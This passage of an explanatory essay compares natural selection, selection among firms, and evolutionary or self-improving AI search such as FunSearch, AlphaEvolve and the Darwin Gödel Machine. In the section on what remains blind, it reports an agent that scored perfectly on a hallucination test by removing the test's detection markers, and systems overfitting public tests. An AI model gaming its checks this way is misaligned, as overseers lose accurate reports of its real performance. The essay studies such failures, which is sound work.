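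ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Growth is fastest when *f* = *p*. A lineage that made only wet-year seeds would do better in every wet year and die out in the first dry one. With any other *f*, the average loss of growth per generation is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now between the odds in the environment and the odds the lineage is betting on. Near the best value, the loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

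In Lo and Zhao's example, the climate then changes, and the probability of a wet year rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that happens to have *f* = 0.6 already, and everyone else has *f* = 0.4. The unadapted majority loses 0.081 in log growth per generation (Lo and Zhao's Δ), so the adapted lineage gains on it by about 8 per cent per generation. The loss for the whole population depends only on its average *f*.

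### Three ways to adapt

With selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the adapted lineage outgrows the other. With inherited learning, the unadapted lineage also closes a fraction λ (0.1 in the example) of its remaining gap each generation and passes the improvement on.

Agent-directed search adds a step before the learning. The unadapted lineage produces *n* variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, between zero and ρ. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the new optimum, and learning continues from there. The example uses one variant per generation and ρ = ½.

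The table shows how fast the logarithm of the loss falls in the long run. *G* is the average of −ln(1 − ρ*U*), where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Typical fall in the loss per generation | Generations until 1% of the loss remains | Until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 15% | 145 | 160 |
| With inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 19% | 22 | 33 |
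| With learning and search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 56% | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Selection alone needs 145 generations where agent-directed search needs 6.2 cycles, so selection would take less time only if its generations were more than about 23 times shorter than those cycles. Fast-breeding organisms could meet that condition. Lenski's bacteria go through 145 generations in 22 days, so they would finish before a self-modifying system that needed more than about three and a half days per cycle.

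Much of the 23-fold difference arises early, because more than 110 of the 145 generations pass before the adapted lineage makes up half of the population. After that, selection is less far behind, taking 15 generations to reduce the remaining loss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, against 2.8 for search. If one individual in ten were already adapted at the start, selection would take about 60 generations by the model's formulas, and a cycle ten times shorter would let it match search's speed. If only one in a million were, it would need about 200 generations and a cycle 32 times shorter.

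Search always beats learning in this model, but learning beats selection in the long run only if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

which is 0.078 in the example. In other words, learning must close a larger share of the gap per generation than the share by which the unadapted lineage falls behind. Slow learning can even be worse than none. With λ at 0.01, adaptation takes 223 generations instead of 145, because the majority improves just enough to wear away the adapted lineage's advantage. That lineage then never takes over, and the slow learners have to go nearly all the way themselves.

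### Where the extra speed comes from

The model includes no new mutations. If nobody had *f* = 0.6 at the start, a population would never adapt by selection alone, whereas learning and search would work as well as before. In a real population, mutation could produce the right variant, or a helpful intermediate one, but this might take a long time.

Selection also takes longer when the change is smaller. If wet years had risen only from 50 to 60 per cent, the adapted lineage would have a quarter of the advantage, and selection would need about 570 generations. Learning and search would take about as long as before, because they close a share of whatever gap remains.

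The assumption that every designed variant moves in the right direction is more doubtful. With one variant per generation, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from this assumption. If half the variants went the wrong way and the evaluator rejected them, the process would take about ten generations, and selection could match this speed with a cycle 15 times shorter. Even this estimate favours the designer, because behaviour in the model is a single number and a random change has an even chance of helping, whereas a program of several hundred lines can change in vastly more ways, most of them useless.

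Adding more variants brings diminishing returns. Ten per generation cut the time to 3.9 generations and twenty to about 3.7, and no number could bring it below three, because each variant closes at most half of the gap. If one variant could close the whole gap, *G* would be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of *n*. When each variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning, the cheapest plan uses nine variants if ρ is 1, five if it is 0.5 and three if it is 0.2. The cheapest plan therefore involves less search on harder problems, where no single attempt can get far.

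Learning also moves in the right direction from the first generation, but the model does not specify how the learners find out which direction is right. In six generations there are only six years, each wet or dry. Anyone using those six to infer whether the probability of a wet year was 0.4 or 0.6 would be wrong about 32 per cent of the time.

Lo and Zhao's formula for the growth of the adapted lineage is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The lineage's share of the population changes exactly as an ideal statistician's confidence in the new climate would, starting from one chance in 10,000. A planner with the same initial doubt and no evidence except the weather would also need about 145 generations. Learning and search are faster in the model because they get information about the new optimum from another source. So the figure of 23 applies only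 where such information exists, for example where a computer can score every candidate correctly.

### Improving towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong optimum. Search and learning then bring behaviour to the wrong value exactly as fast as they would have brought it to the right one, and adding variants speeds this up. The evaluator records steady progress throughout, but the true loss settles above zero.

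Selection can still correct the error because it acts on actual offspring rather than on the evaluator's scores. The lineage that kept the right behaviour slowly outgrows the one that learned the wrong one, and the population's loss shrinks at a rate equal to twice the remaining difference in growth.

Selection takes much longer to remove a slightly wrong evaluator than a badly wrong one, though the slightly wrong one does less damage per generation. Suppose the right value is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. Search removes about 94 per cent of the original loss within about ten generations, but by Lo and Zhao's formula the lineage with the correct target then needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If the evaluator's target were 0.30, search would more than double the original loss, and the correct lineage would reach half of the population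 in about 50 generations.

This recovery requires that at least one member of the population kept the right behaviour. If every member learned from the same faulty evaluator, selection would have no better behaviour to favour.

### Programs written by language models

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a working system of this kind that Google DeepMind built for open problems in mathematics. In each round, FunSearch shows a language model two earlier programs in order of score, and the model writes a third. An evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. Programs with high scores appear more often in later prompts. Several groups of programs evolve separately, and from time to time the system clears the worse half of the groups and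 refills them with copies of the best programs from the others.

One of the problems was to find the largest possible "cap set", a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It also raised a lower bound on how fast such sets can grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and used it to improve the results further. The results took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

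*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to FunSearch that evolves whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. It does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. It also gives the models more information about earlier attempts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent.

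The program behind the matrix result took 15 mutations to develop, and these were unlike copying errors. In one, the language model made the starting numbers smaller and added a comment predicting that this untested change would favour solutions with fewer multiplications. In Kronfeldner's terms, the cause of the variation is closely coupled to the cause of selection, though not perfectly, since many such predictions are wrong.

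People still decide what counts as better. AlphaEvolve's users supply the scoring program and a first solution, and this can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

Other groups have since built similar tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the approach to the old problem of how many ones a table of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

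### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the program under selection also writes the variants. The name refers to a theoretical machine that would rewrite its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and procedures. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads logs of its test results, proposes an improvement, and edits its own software. The system tests the resulting agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

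After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The evolved agent also outperformed the original when both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model not used in the search, solving 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks compared with 19.0 per cent.

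In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, progress soon tapered off when the original agent wrote all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. When the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, one bad change held back everything that followed. On the way to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's. The archive let the search get through these temporary losses without planning for them, because a low-scoring agent still had some chance of becoming a parent.

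The rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants rather than by its own score. This values a change for what it makes possible later, which natural selection cannot do in advance. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system modify the procedure that writes the modifications.

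### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Its agents had proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search in which groups of agents received different versions of the problem, some to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing a version that a computer could check line by line took another 17 hours. The work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces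 of words). OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution because the agents produced many approaches and built on the promising ones. The scale also fits their model of an agent that wants speed however many resources that takes, which should generate as many variants as it can. But planning played a larger part than the comparison suggests. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

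A proof checker accepts only complete proofs, so it would have been little use for selecting among half-finished attempts in the Navier–Stokes search. It would have given almost every early attempt a score of zero, as would a version of Dawkins's weasel program that rewards only the whole phrase. Agents and people instead chose which incomplete ideas to pursue by reasoning about where each might lead. The search is therefore better evidence of what deliberate optimization can do with many parallel trials than of the power of selection.

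### What remains blind?

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model can predict some effects of each change, but the loop around it can't. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 rounds, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The best program at the end was typically six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so most rounds went into branches that didn't lead to the best program. Lo and Zhao's assumption that every variant makes progress was therefore far from true in these runs.

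About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds earlier. The share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. A programmer who remembered the earlier attempts would waste less effort, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what its lineage has already deleted.

The models also spent much of their time on small adjustments. They most often changed numerical settings, although bringing in outside software, making the code more efficient and redesigning its structure were each more likely to raise the score. In mathematics, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their settings with a standard method, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result was at least as good as the best program from the entire run. In these cases, the language model probably contributed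 mainly the early change in structure, and simple tuning could have replaced much of the later evolution.

Better memory and search methods would reduce this waste, but they wouldn't correct the score. Pelleriti and colleagues retested the winning programs from the programming problems on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems: their public scores rose while their performance on the hidden tests fell. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

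A clearer case arose when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect the problem. A language model might well understand that this would not make an agent more honest, but the selection rule compares only scores, so it keeps the change anyway. A more capable writer of variants will find such changes sooner.

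*AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces the fixed evolutionary loop with an agent that runs the whole search, so the verifier's score is the main part of the process that remains blind. Such an agent can plan several steps ahead and remember what failed. It may still exploit a faulty score if it doesn't represent what people wanted the score to measure, or if it gives that no weight.

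## How strong is selection among firms?

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the usual textbook assumption that firms maximise their profits. He argued that managers cannot do this on purpose when the future is uncertain, because every option has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. An economy may still end up with mostly efficient firms, because those that make a profit survive and those that keep losing money disappear, whatever their managers intended.

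### Success without foresight

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on random roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there start moving again, although nobody has changed route. An observer might well credit the lucky travellers with good judgment.

A rise in wages can work in a similar way. Suppose every employer tells a survey that the rise has not affected how many people they employ. Firms that happened to have more machinery and fewer workers have a cost advantage, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine even if no manager responded to the higher wages.

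Profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, so some firms profit even in a market full of badly run ones. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. Roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about ten after a thousand.

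The economist Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that a business prospers and expands if it behaves as a profit maximiser would, whether through calculation, habit or chance, so economists can treat firms as if they maximised profits. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this argument in a doctoral thesis with simple models of an evolving industry and finding that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. One obvious requirement is that firms keep doing whatever made them profitable. If a successful firm behaves differently the next year, its growth does not make the successful behaviour more common.

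### What firms pass on

The theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982) is built around routines, the procedures a firm repeats without working them out afresh. Researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology had found that large companies set prices and output mostly by standard procedures, rather than by comparing alternatives each time. Winter thinks this is often sensible, since top managers have other things to attend to.

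In this scheme, new routines provide the variation. When a firm closes, its routines are lost unless somebody else has learned them. Heredity is less straightforward, since a growing firm repeats its routines on a larger scale and other firms copy them. Alchian had already called imitation the counterpart of genetic heredity, with innovation as mutation and positive profits as natural selection. People who copy a rival badly sometimes improve on the original by accident. Harré (2025) notes in *From Firms to Computation* that routines pass sideways between organisations as well as down the generations.

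### Do firms copy themselves well enough?

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that competition among firms is real but cannot accumulate many improvements. In the Price equation, selection changes the next generation only through traits that offspring inherit. A company sometimes creates another company by splitting off a division, but much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be in both. If companies no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. Errors in copying DNA, by contrast, are so rare that an improvement can last long enough for another to build on it.

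A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose selection improves a trait by one unit in every generation, and each new firm keeps a share *h* of its parent's advantage over an ordinary firm. However long this continues, the inherited advantage can never exceed

*h*/(1 − *h*) units.

If new firms keep half of the advantage, the limit is one unit. If they keep 99 per cent, it is 99.

Yudkowsky compares bankruptcy to the death of stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible tonight, but the survivors don't pass on their longevity, so nobody expects to find stars with complicated machinery for burning longer. Companies do have complicated machinery, which Yudkowsky attributes to the people who designed it. They supply complex "mutations" of about a thousand bits, and bankruptcy adds only a handful more. A handful seems about right, because if one firm in ten closed each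 year, about 4 per cent would last 30 years, and surviving that long would amount to about 4.6 bits of selection even if luck played no part.

But selection can matter a great deal without building anything complicated. A comment on the essay imagines self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them after a while. If one machine's copies lack a working circuit, they will soon outnumber all the others, without a second mutation. Among firms, a simple habit such as spending less on safety could spread this way if it reliably made a firm grow faster.

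### How practices spread between firms

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that business practices can spread without firms having offspring. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Someone who earns a 20 per cent return can attract investors, and other people will start similar businesses, whereas a gene spreads only through reproduction. If Henry Ford's cars had spread that way, he would have had to build one car, sell it, use the money to build 1.01 cars on average, and repeat this until there were a million. At 1 per cent growth a round, that would take about 1,400 rounds.

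Employees also take methods with them when they change jobs, and a company that buys a rival can replace the rival's procedures with its own. *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) found that Danish manufacturers became more productive after hiring people from more productive firms. The average firm gained about 0.35 per cent a year, which is small compared with the differences in productivity between firms.

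Good practices can take decades to spread. Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others promoted to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but which few companies adopted. An experiment with Indian textile firms, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), suggests why. Some of the firms received free advice on standard management practices, and their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Lack of information was the main reason the firms had not already adopted these practices. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, partly because the owners of better-managed ones had too little time to manage an expansion.

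Imitation lets markets adapt faster than Yudkowsky's model of inheritance suggests, but it is also less blind. A manager who copies a rival usually has some idea of why the rival is doing well, and can adopt one practice without taking over the whole firm. Sometimes, though, the manager understands very little. Alchian suspected that firms copied conventional price mark-ups and "proper" advertising policies from past successes without being able to fully justify them.

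### What the productivity figures show

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if selection or imitation worked quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) publishes figures on these differences with the Census Bureau for 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as a plant at the 25th. Some of this gap comes from differences in equipment and materials. The ratio was about 1.7 for total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs. In 1987 the two ratios were smaller, at about 2.3 and 1.6.

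A wide spread in productivity doesn't prove that selection is weak, because new ideas keep creating differences while competition removes them. Productivity is also measured from revenue, so a plant that can charge more than its rivals looks more productive. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues add in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* that the spread may reflect market structure, differences in technology and obstacles to moving resources between firms. Even so, plants with a large disadvantage evidently stay in business for quite a long time.

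They do so even though closures are common. In recent decades, roughly one in ten US establishments has closed each year. The Census Bureau calculates this rate by dividing the year's closures by the average number of establishments open in that year and the year before. Poleg's chart of census data, *New establishments as a share of active establishments*, shows that new establishments have become a smaller share of the total since the late 1970s, so fewer new variants now enter the market relative to its size.

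A 10 per cent exit rate could raise average productivity by at most about 7 per cent in a single year. This estimate assumes that the least productive tenth of plants close and exact copies of the survivors replace them. It uses the 1987 figures, which imply that the standard deviation of log total factor productivity within an average industry was about 0.34.

The actual contribution was far smaller. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, divided up the roughly 10 per cent growth in US manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987.

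| Source of growth in total factor productivity | Share |
|---|---|
| Improvement within surviving plants | 48% |
| Changes in surviving plants' market shares | 26% |
| New plants replacing those that closed | 26% |

Replacement therefore added less than 0.3 per cent a year, about one twenty-fifth of the ideal figure. Plants that close are often small, some close for reasons unrelated to productivity, and new plants are not copies of the best old ones.

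The changes in market share helped mainly because plants that became more productive also grew, so the 26 per cent is partly a result of improvement within plants. The split also depends on how productivity is measured. For output per hour, improvement within plants accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

A more recent estimate covers nearly the whole private economy. In *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) inferred the sources of growth from job gains and losses at US businesses between 1983 and 2013. They attribute most of the growth to existing firms rather than new ones, and more of it to firms improving their own products than to firms replacing each other's. This evidence is indirect, but like the manufacturing figures, it suggests that selection among firms is a substantial source of growth and probably not the main one.

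### Do markets favour accurate beliefs?

Selection might work better in financial markets, where a trader with good judgment can grow rich without building factories or training staff. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this happens.

Their main result concerns complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome. Suppose trader A keeps a share *a* of wealth in each round and spends the rest, while trader B keeps a share *b*. If both divide their bets in proportion to the odds they believe in, the logarithm of A's wealth relative to B's grows on average by

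ln(*a*/*b*) + D_B − D_A per round.

Here D_A and D_B are the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true odds and each trader's beliefs, so more accurate beliefs mean a smaller D.

Two investors, A and B, bet repeatedly on an event with a 60 per cent chance. A knows the chance, while B thinks it is 50 per cent. If they save equally, A gains on B by about 2 per cent per round, and needs about 230 rounds to go from 1 per cent of their combined wealth to half. But if A keeps 95 per cent of wealth each round and B keeps 98, B's thrift outweighs the mistake, and B eventually owns nearly everything. Blume and Easley show that in complete markets, beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run, regardless of attitudes to risk.

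Real markets are incomplete, so the result can fail in them. A trader who is too optimistic about an investment may save more because of it, and end up richer than one who judges it correctly. In a 1992 model where everyone saved the same share of their wealth, traders with accurate beliefs could still lose by taking the wrong amount of risk. For example, a trader who correctly gives an event a 60 per cent chance but bets everything on it each time is ruined the first time it doesn't happen.

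Blume and Easley applied similar reasoning to firms in 2002. When firms can grow only by reinvesting their profits, selection favours profit maximisers, as Friedman had said, although the economy as a whole may still be inefficient. But if outside investors can fund growth, selection may not favour profit maximisers, because the firms that attract the most money are not necessarily the ones that use it best.

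### Slow selection around fast planning

Most economic activity takes place inside firms, where people generally follow instructions and plans instead of trading with one another. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them, with green filling most of the picture. Another economist, Ronald Coase, explained why so much activity happens inside firms by pointing to the costs of using markets, such as negotiating every task and guarding against betrayal.

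Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as a two-level process. The outer level is bankruptcy, which is slow and wasteful but depends on whether a firm really has the money to continue. The inner level is planning, through which firms learn much faster but may pursue the wrong target or rely on a bad model.

Branwen illustrates the difference with a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions over many years about staff, premises, research and advertising, and get one bit of information in return. If the firm fails, they can't tell from that bit whether the cause was the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a war. As with genes, good decisions can be identified only statistically, after a great many failures.

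Planners inside the firm get much richer feedback. A delivery company can compare each route with its forecast and change the next day's routes that night. Soviet economists had the mathematics for this kind of planning but far too little computing power to run a whole economy with it. Large companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables.

A planner can also be wrong for years, for example by expanding to meet demand that never arrives. Bankruptcy limits how long this can continue, even if nobody in the firm admits the mistake. But it corrects only mistakes that cost the firm money. If a factory makes its neighbours ill and never has to pay for the harm, selection by profit gives the owners no reason to stop.

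In this view, planners do most of the designing in a market economy, and selection would accomplish very little without them. Suppose eight million businesses, roughly the number of establishments in the United States, made all their decisions at random. By the best-of-*n* formula, choosing the best of them would supply at most about 21 bits, enough to specify four or five letters of text. Further rounds could add more only if new businesses reliably copied the old ones, which firms do badly.

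The productivity figures don't separate planning from selection cleanly. Improvement inside a plant includes a good deal of trial and error, and investors often move money between firms because of a forecast. Even so, there is little doubt that deliberate decisions account for more of the productivity growth than bankruptcy does.

Managers also respond to selection before it happens. A manager who expects a cheaper rival to take the firm's customers may cut costs at once, so competition can change an industry even if no firm fails. Suppose half of an industry, by sales, pays for a safety measure that slows those firms' growth by 3 percentage points a year relative to the rest. Selection alone would take about a century to reduce their share to 5 per cent. If the managers foresee this, they may all drop the measure in the next budget.

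## How fast could selection among AI systems run?

In the earlier example, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage took 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. 768 cycles would take about two years at one a day, and about a month at one an hour. Some AI products already complete a cycle in less than two hours, although such a cycle differs a good deal from a generation of natural selection.

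### How long is a cycle?

Anthropic released eight flagship AI models and OpenAI six between the start of 2026 and 22 September, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Together, that is one every 19 days, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. But models from rival companies do not usually descend from one another. Within Anthropic's Opus line, releases came about two months apart: Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

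Companies can update an existing model much more often. The coding tool Cursor includes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained Tab on whether users accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version of their scoring rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

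0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 points,

so the model scores best if it shows only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw far fewer unwanted ones.

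*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each training cycle for Composer, Cursor's agent for longer tasks, took about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turned billions of tokens of user interactions into a training signal, adjusted all the model's parameters, and checked the new version on standard tasks before release. In an A/B test, 2.28 per cent more of the improved model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

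*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The system's parameters are mostly lists of numbers representing individual users and items. ByteDance sends recently changed lists to the live system about once a minute, but updates the neural network shared by all users only once a day, because those parameters change more slowly. The changes sent each minute are therefore mostly new information about particular people and videos, rather than new general rules.

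Shorter update cycles also brought diminishing returns. In a simulation with advertising data, Liu and colleagues measured how often the model ranked an advert that somebody clicked above one that nobody did. It did so about 79.4 per cent of the time without updates, 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours, 79.78 per cent with hourly updates and 79.80 per cent with half-hourly ones.

A/B tests take longer, but a company can run thousands of them in parallel. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and most take two weeks or less. At two weeks each, 10,000 tests a year means about 385 running at any moment. Google's *Improving Search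 with rigorous testing* reports 16,871 experiments on live traffic and 4,781 launches in 2023, or about 13 launches a day.

| Process | One cycle | Cycles per year | Time for 768 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproduction | 25 years | 0.04 | 19,200 years |
| Claude Opus releases | 2 months | 6 | About 125 years |
| Typical A/B test | 2 weeks | 26 | 29 years |
| Composer | 5 hours | 1,750 | 160 days |
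| Lenski's bacteria | 3.6 hours | 2,400 | 116 days |
| Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 4,400 to 5,800 | 48 to 64 days |
| Monolith's user and item lists | About a minute | 525,000 | 13 hours |

One cycle at Cursor or ByteDance may achieve more than a generation of random mutation and selection, because both companies use gradient training.

### Copying the winner

AI products rarely need 768 cycles to spread an improvement. Natural selection needs them because, as Yudkowsky puts it in the essay on Read the Sequences, no "Evolution Fairy" notices a successful gene and gives it to everyone. When a test shows that one version of a product is better, a software company can copy it to all its users within days or even minutes.

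Suppose a new version raises the share of users who return the next day from 50 to 51.5 per cent, a relative advantage of 3 per cent. The company needs about 18,000 users on each version to detect this reliably. One two-week test with 36,000 people then replaces the 768 generations. It also loses fewer good variants. About 94 per cent of mutations with a 3 per cent advantage die out while they are rare, whereas a test of this size fails to detect one such improvement in five.

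Where no single company controls the market, customers spread a model by switching to it. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in data from the web hosting company Vercel. Most of the traffic went to models less than two months old.

Copying the winner everywhere also removes all the variation at once, so selection stops until new variants appear. The pace of improvement depends on how quickly useful variants arrive and how much time and data it takes to tell them from useless ones.

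Most ideas that companies test do not help. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collect estimates of the share that succeed, which range from 33 per cent at Microsoft to 8 per cent in Airbnb's search team, with Netflix and Booking.com at about 10 per cent. These success rates are still far higher than those of random mutations, because people designed the variants.

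AI may soon make ideas much easier to come by. 新智元 cites an Anthropic report that the share of AI research and development work Claude could lead independently rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If agents can write a thousand plausible variants of a product in a day, there will be too few users to test them all.

### How many users does a test need?

The number of users needed depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the metric between users, *n* the number of users on each version, and δ the true difference between the versions. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

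By convention, testers accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by luck only 5 per cent of the time. To pass that threshold in 80 per cent of tests, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) for *n* gives about

*n* = 16σ²/δ² users per arm.

For a yes-or-no outcome with a 50 per cent rate, σ² is 0.25.

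| Change in a 50% rate | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4 million |
| 0.05 points | 16 million |
| 0.01 points | 400 million |

A company with a very large user base can therefore select for changes whose effects are too small for a company with few users to detect. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many users, so a platform with 10,000 times as many users as a start-up can detect effects a hundred times smaller.

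A rise from 50 to 50.05 per cent is a relative advantage of 0.1 per cent. A mutation with that advantage would take about 35,000 generations to spread through a population of 32 million. A platform that can put 32 million people into one test may be able to find the improvement in two weeks.

Natural selection can favour much smaller advantages than a single A/B test can detect, because the variants compete over many generations, whereas the test is over in days. In a population of 32 million, a mutation with no effect has a one in 32 million chance of taking over by luck, while one with a small fitness advantage *s* has a chance of roughly 2*s*. Selection can therefore favour advantages thousands of times smaller than 0.1 per cent.

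Selection by testing is almost random when a test has too few users. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page appeared to raise sales by 337 per cent. The test had about 80 visitors for each version of the page. It would have needed 41,642 for each to reliably detect a 10 per cent improvement, and with 80 its chance of detecting one was about 3 per cent. When the chance of detecting a real effect is under 10 per cent, a statistically significant result is nearly as likely to point in the wrong direction as the right one.

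The number of users limits how many tests even a giant platform can run. Suppose a platform has a billion users, each of whom can be in only one test at a time. If each two-week test uses 32 million people, the platform can run 31 tests at once and about 800 a year. If one idea in ten gives a 0.1 per cent advantage and the others do nothing, it will find about 64 of the 80 good ideas and also adopt about 18 useless ones that looked good by luck. After a year, these changes would raise a 50 per cent rate to a little over 53 per cent.

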